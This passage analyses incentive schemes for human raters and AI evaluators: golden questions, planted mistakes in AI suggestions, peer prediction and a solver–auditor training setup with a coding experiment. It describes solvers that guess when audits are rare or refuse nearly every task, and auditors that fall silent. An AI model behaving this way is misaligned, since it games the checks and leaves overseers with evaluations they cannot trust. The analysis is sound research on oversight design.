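Deb, Li and Mukherjee (2016), in *Relational contracts with subjective peer evaluations*, study firms that base part of workers' pay on colleagues' reports about them. They show that when one person does the work and another evaluates it, truthful reporting is easy to secure, and the firm can do as well as if it could see everyone's effort, even in a one-off job.

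The result fails when workers evaluate one another. Suppose a firm fines a worker only if the team's output is poor and both workers have received bad reports. A worker who shirks can then escape the fine by praising the other. In an earlier draft, Deb and colleagues show that the best contract therefore doesn't base a worker's pay on that worker's own reports. This holds even in a version of the model where a worker's report about a colleague contains information about the worker's own effort.

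Raters usually have little to gain from misreporting a model's performance, because the model doesn't score them. But if the company has them check each other's labels and pays a bonus to the best raters, each rater gains by marking the others down.

A flat wage gives raters no financial reason to read the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models a careless rater as someone who reads some of the answers and guesses on the rest. With pass-or-fail labels, guessing has a J of 0. If a rater who reads every answer has a J of 0.8, one who reads half and guesses on the rest has a J of 0.4.

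The closest equivalent for an AI judge is to freeze its weights, so that nothing it reports can change it. A frozen judge has no stake in what it reports and, unlike a person, doesn't put in less effort. But it can't learn to catch the tricks that the trained model discovers.

### Planted questions

To give raters a reason to work, a company can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, called golden questions. The golden-questions paper turns this into a contract with three steps:

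1. The company mixes $n$ golden questions with the ordinary ones.
2. It estimates how committed the rater is, using the level of commitment that makes the rater's answers to the golden questions most likely.
3. If the estimate passes a cutoff, the rater gets a base wage and a bonus. Otherwise the rater gets only the base wage.

A bonus based on golden questions, which have known answers, is a hypothesis test, but the rater knows the rule and responds to it. Suppose the company wants raters to be right 90% of the time and withholds the bonus below 80%. A rater who stays at 90% accuracy would lose the bonus through bad luck less than once in 1,000 times with 100 golden questions, and less than once in ten million with 400. That rater could save effort by letting accuracy slip toward 80%, with little risk of losing the bonus.

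To keep raters at 90%, the company has to move the cutoff close to 90%, so more raters who did what the company wanted miss the bonus by chance. The paper proves that under the best contract of this kind, the chance of missing the bonus falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 to 400 golden questions divides that chance by about 2.3.

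Raters dislike risky pay and want compensation for it. If they didn't mind risk, a single golden question would be enough. Paying in proportion to the number of correct answers reduces the cost of risk faster, at a rate of $1/n$, but gives the company less control over how hard raters work.

The theory also requires golden questions to have clear answers and to look like the other questions. If raters can spot them, they can answer those carefully and guess on the rest. The paper proposes using the comparisons that a reward model is most certain about. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

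They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read nine pairs of answers, mostly to harmful requests, and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were planted. For half of the participants these looked like ordinary pairs, and for the other half they contained an instruction to pick a particular answer. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 for getting both planted questions right. The table shows accuracy on the other seven:

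| Planted questions | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The questions that looked ordinary separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the gap was four points larger, which is weak evidence with 45 people per group and seven questions each. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment tests how well planted questions identify careless raters, not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

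The selection method also denies the bonus to raters who disagree with the reward model's most confident judgments, even when the reward model is wrong. If the company then drops those raters, the next reward model will learn from people who share the old one's mistakes.

Planted questions can't be used with ordinary users, who write their own prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and the user gains little by choosing carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

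$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

The company has to know $\mu$, which Cai and Li suggest estimating from a few tens of expert labels. With 30 labels, the typical error is about 0.08. If the true value is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.7, a fully attentive user looks only half attentive. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style also looks careless, so the filter can remove honest minority opinions.

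### When raters have AI help

Raters increasingly start from a label suggested by an AI and correct any errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this undermines payment for accuracy, because when the AI is nearly always right, a rater can be too by accepting every suggestion.

In their model, the AI makes a mistake with probability $p$, and a rater who makes an effort $e$ catches it with a probability that rises with effort. Take the simple case where that probability is $e$ itself and the effort costs the rater $e^2/2$. If the company pays $R$ for each correct label, the rater's average pay is

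$$R\,(1 - p + p\,e)$$

An extra unit of effort adds only $Rp$ to it, so the rater chooses $e = Rp$. To get an effort of 0.8, the company has to pay $0.8/p$ for each correct label:

| AI error rate | Pay per correct label | Average pay with effort of 0.8 | Average pay with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 | 15.20 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 |

In each row, the effort earns the rater 0.64 and costs 0.32. The rest of the pay is for accepting correct suggestions, and it grows without limit as the AI improves.

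Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on which labels are correct and never falls when more are correct, the average payment to a rater who doesn't mind risk must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, whatever the formula. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy, and payments for agreeing with other raters. Golden questions chosen for their obvious answers are especially vulnerable, because the AI probably gets them right.

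Their remedy is to plant mistakes in the AI's suggestions. On a random share $\rho$ of tasks, the company makes the assistant give a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus $b$ if the rater corrects it. In the simple case above, the rater's best effort becomes

$$e = \rho\,b$$

The formula no longer includes the AI's natural error rate. With one task in ten planted and a bonus of 8, the effort is again 0.8, and the average payment is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8, or 0.64 per task, which equals the part of the pay in the table that rewarded effort.

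Planting mistakes in more tasks encourages effort, but those tasks yield no new labels. If the bonus is 8, each task also costs a fixed wage of 1, and planting costs almost nothing, the best share of tasks to plant mistakes in is about 11% under Yin and colleagues' formula.

The company can plant mistakes by altering correct suggestions, but raters may learn to recognise the alterations. It can also reuse real mistakes that raters caught in the past, which look natural but are in limited supply. If raters use their own chatbot, the company doesn't control the suggestions, so it has to choose tasks that AI tends to get wrong, and those may not resemble the work it needs.

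The model also assumes that effort never makes a label worse. In practice, if a rater sees a mistake in every tenth suggestion when the AI's real rate is one in a hundred, the rater may start to overrule correct suggestions. Yin and colleagues tested their method only in simulations with perfectly rational raters. The method, combined with a better choice of which items to label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data.

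*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) presents an earlier, similar contract from economics for motivating a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. As Deb and colleagues describe it, the employer occasionally asks the worker in secret to shirk and rewards the monitor for noticing. The worker could spoil the test by warning the monitor. A developer testing an AI judge avoids this problem by writing the bad answers itself, though the judge may learn to catch only the kinds of failure the developer thought of.

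### Paying for agreement

On matters of opinion, a company may have no questions with known answers to plant as checks on its raters. It can still pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, but paying for simple agreement teaches them to guess the popular opinion.

Suppose 90% of answers are good and each rater, working independently, judges an answer correctly 80% of the time. Because most answers are good, a rater who thinks an answer is bad should still expect a 62% chance that a colleague will call it good. The rater is therefore more likely to match the colleague by lying.

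Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, makes honest reporting pay by taking account of how likely each match was. In a simple version, a rater earns 1 if their report matches a colleague's report on the same answer. They lose 1 if it matches the colleague's report on a different, randomly chosen answer. In the example, the average payments are:

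| Rater's real opinion | Report | Matches on the same answer | Matches on a different answer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 38% | 26% | +0.12 |
| Bad | Good | 62% | 74% | −0.12 |
| Good | Good | 78% | 74% | +0.04 |
| Good | Bad | 22% | 26% | −0.04 |

A rater now earns more by reporting honestly in both cases, and one who always reports "good" earns nothing on average. But an honest rater earns an average of only 0.065 per answer, so if reading an answer takes effort that the rater values at 10 cents, one unit of reward has to be worth at least $1.54 to cover that effort.

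The method works only if raters' agreement comes from reading the answer. If two raters secretly decide to call long answers good and short ones bad, and half the answers are long, their ratings always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. Each then earns 0.5 per answer without reading it, nearly eight times what honest raters earn.

This can happen without raters conspiring. If two raters accept the same AI assistant's suggestions, their ratings also match almost every time when they judge the same answer and less often when they judge different ones. AI judges can produce the same pattern through shared biases, and Kohli's nine judges made highly correlated mistakes. Training judges with this kind of reward could reinforce their reliance on features that mislead them all.

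Deb and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about workers who evaluate each other. Paying for matching reports can be efficient if the reports match when both workers make an effort and stop matching when either shirks. If effort doesn't affect how closely the reports match, the best contract doesn't depend on whether they match.

Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, comes from Drazen Prelec, who published it in 2004. Each rater gives an opinion and predicts what share of the others will give each opinion. The payment has two parts:

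- The opinion earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so an opinion that is more common than people predicted earns money.
- The prediction loses money according to how far it is from the actual shares.

Suppose 40% of raters call an answer bad, but everyone predicted that 25% would. Raters who said "bad" score $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47, and those who said "good" score $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. If one unit is a dollar, the raters who said "bad" gain 42 cents each and the others lose 28 cents each, so the gains and losses cancel across the group.

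Paying raters for ratings that prove more common than predicted rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A rater who dislikes an answer therefore expects "bad" ratings to be more common than the average prediction. This method requires many raters who share similar background beliefs, don't coordinate, and trust a payment formula that few of them will understand. Laboratory tests of the most popular rules for paying people to state their beliefs found that the incentives discouraged truthful reports.

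A payment can also be too small to outweigh a rater's wish to steer the model. The median method analysed by Kleine Buening and colleagues limits such raters without paying them, but it also relies on strong assumptions.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer is another way of rewarding simple agreement. Subtracting chance agreement wouldn't prevent the accuracy losses that He and colleagues found, because the model repeats the same mistake across its answers to a particular question.

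### Training an auditor against a solver

A developer can reward an AI evaluator's reports through training instead of with money, which the evaluator can't spend. Agarwal and colleagues do this with their solver, which answers questions, and their auditor, which may check the answers.

The solver receives $r_M$, which may be negative, if an audit finds a bad answer, and $r_A$ otherwise. A bad answer also gives the solver a gain $\Omega$, such as approval for a confident guess. The auditor receives $r_{\text{catch}}$ for finding a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every audit.

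Auditing is worthwhile as long as there are enough bad answers to find. If a share $a$ of answers is aligned, meaning good, an audit earns on average

$$(1-a)\,r_{\text{catch}} - a\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$$

The solver, in turn, behaves well if the audit rate times the gap $r_A - r_M$ is larger than $\Omega$. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when both comparisons are exactly balanced:

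$$a^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}}^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and a false-alarm cost of 0.5, the aligned share is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. Let the solver's gain from a bad answer be 0.5:

| Change | Gap between reward and penalty | Audit rate | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 25% | 60% |
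| Harsher penalty for the solver | 4 | 12.5% | 60% |
| False-alarm cost cut to 0.1 | 2 | 25% | 82% |
| Catch reward raised to 5 | 2 | 25% | 89% |

In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces auditing but leaves the aligned share unchanged, which economists call the paradox of penalties. To get better answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which higher penalties did reduce inspection but also reduced misbehavior, which the theory does not predict.

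The judge that settles each audit can be wrong too. If its J is below 1, the required audit rate is the rate from the formula divided by J. With a J of 0.5, the solver in the first row needs auditing half the time instead of a quarter.

Training wouldn't normally settle at this equilibrium. Suppose 80% of answers are aligned. An audit then loses 0.3 on average, so the auditor learns to audit less. Once the audit rate falls below 25%, bad answers get a higher average reward than good ones, and the solver gives more of them. When the aligned share drops below 60%, auditing raises the auditor's average reward again, and the cycle can repeat. Most developers would also prefer good answers with almost no audits, which isn't an equilibrium. Models change gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues try to keep them near that state by changing the rewards during training.

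### The coding experiment

One experiment tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test that should fail if the program had a bug, or stayed silent. Real software tests then showed which model was right.

Each of 80 rounds trained the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75. Between rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well and those it had tried less. It judged them by a score that reflected the developer's priorities:

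| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1 |

Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination. They compared the adaptive rewards with three baselines and measured hallucinations as a share of all attempts and refusals on 200 held-out problems:

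| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Start of training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, same number of training steps | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 1 or 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The adaptive rewards cut the rate by 52% compared with the best baseline. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% with fixed rewards of 1 or 0.

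Much of the drop came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with fixed rewards of 1 or 0, and it scored below the untrained model on the developer's own priorities. A solver can also easily avoid hallucinations by refusing everything. In a separate run, a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did so 97.5% of the time, and its hallucination rate fell to 1%.

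The adaptive solver had learned something about which problems it couldn't solve. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem.

The run with fixed default rewards failed as the theory suggests. By round 46 the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. The solver earned 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for either declining or submitting a wrong program that went uncaught. When the auditor was silent, guessing therefore never earned less than declining and could earn more.

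It is less clear that the controller chose rewards well. Over the 80 rounds it used each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Picking sets at random might have worked as well. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference. The best pairing combined the final solver with the auditor from round 22, so the later auditor training may have added little.

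The experiment used software tests to decide which reports to reward. For tasks without tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags, along with a random share of the unflagged ones. Neither model is told which unflagged answers the judge will see, so an auditor that never flags anything risks a penalty for each bad answer it misses. This is a version of planting mistakes for the auditor to find, but it uses the solver's real mistakes.

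A low review rate makes the estimates noisy because each reviewed answer represents many unflagged ones, 20 at a 5% rate. The penalties must also be large enough, and the judge accurate enough, for bad answers to lose more than they gain. If the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, the scheme can push the solver toward bad answers.
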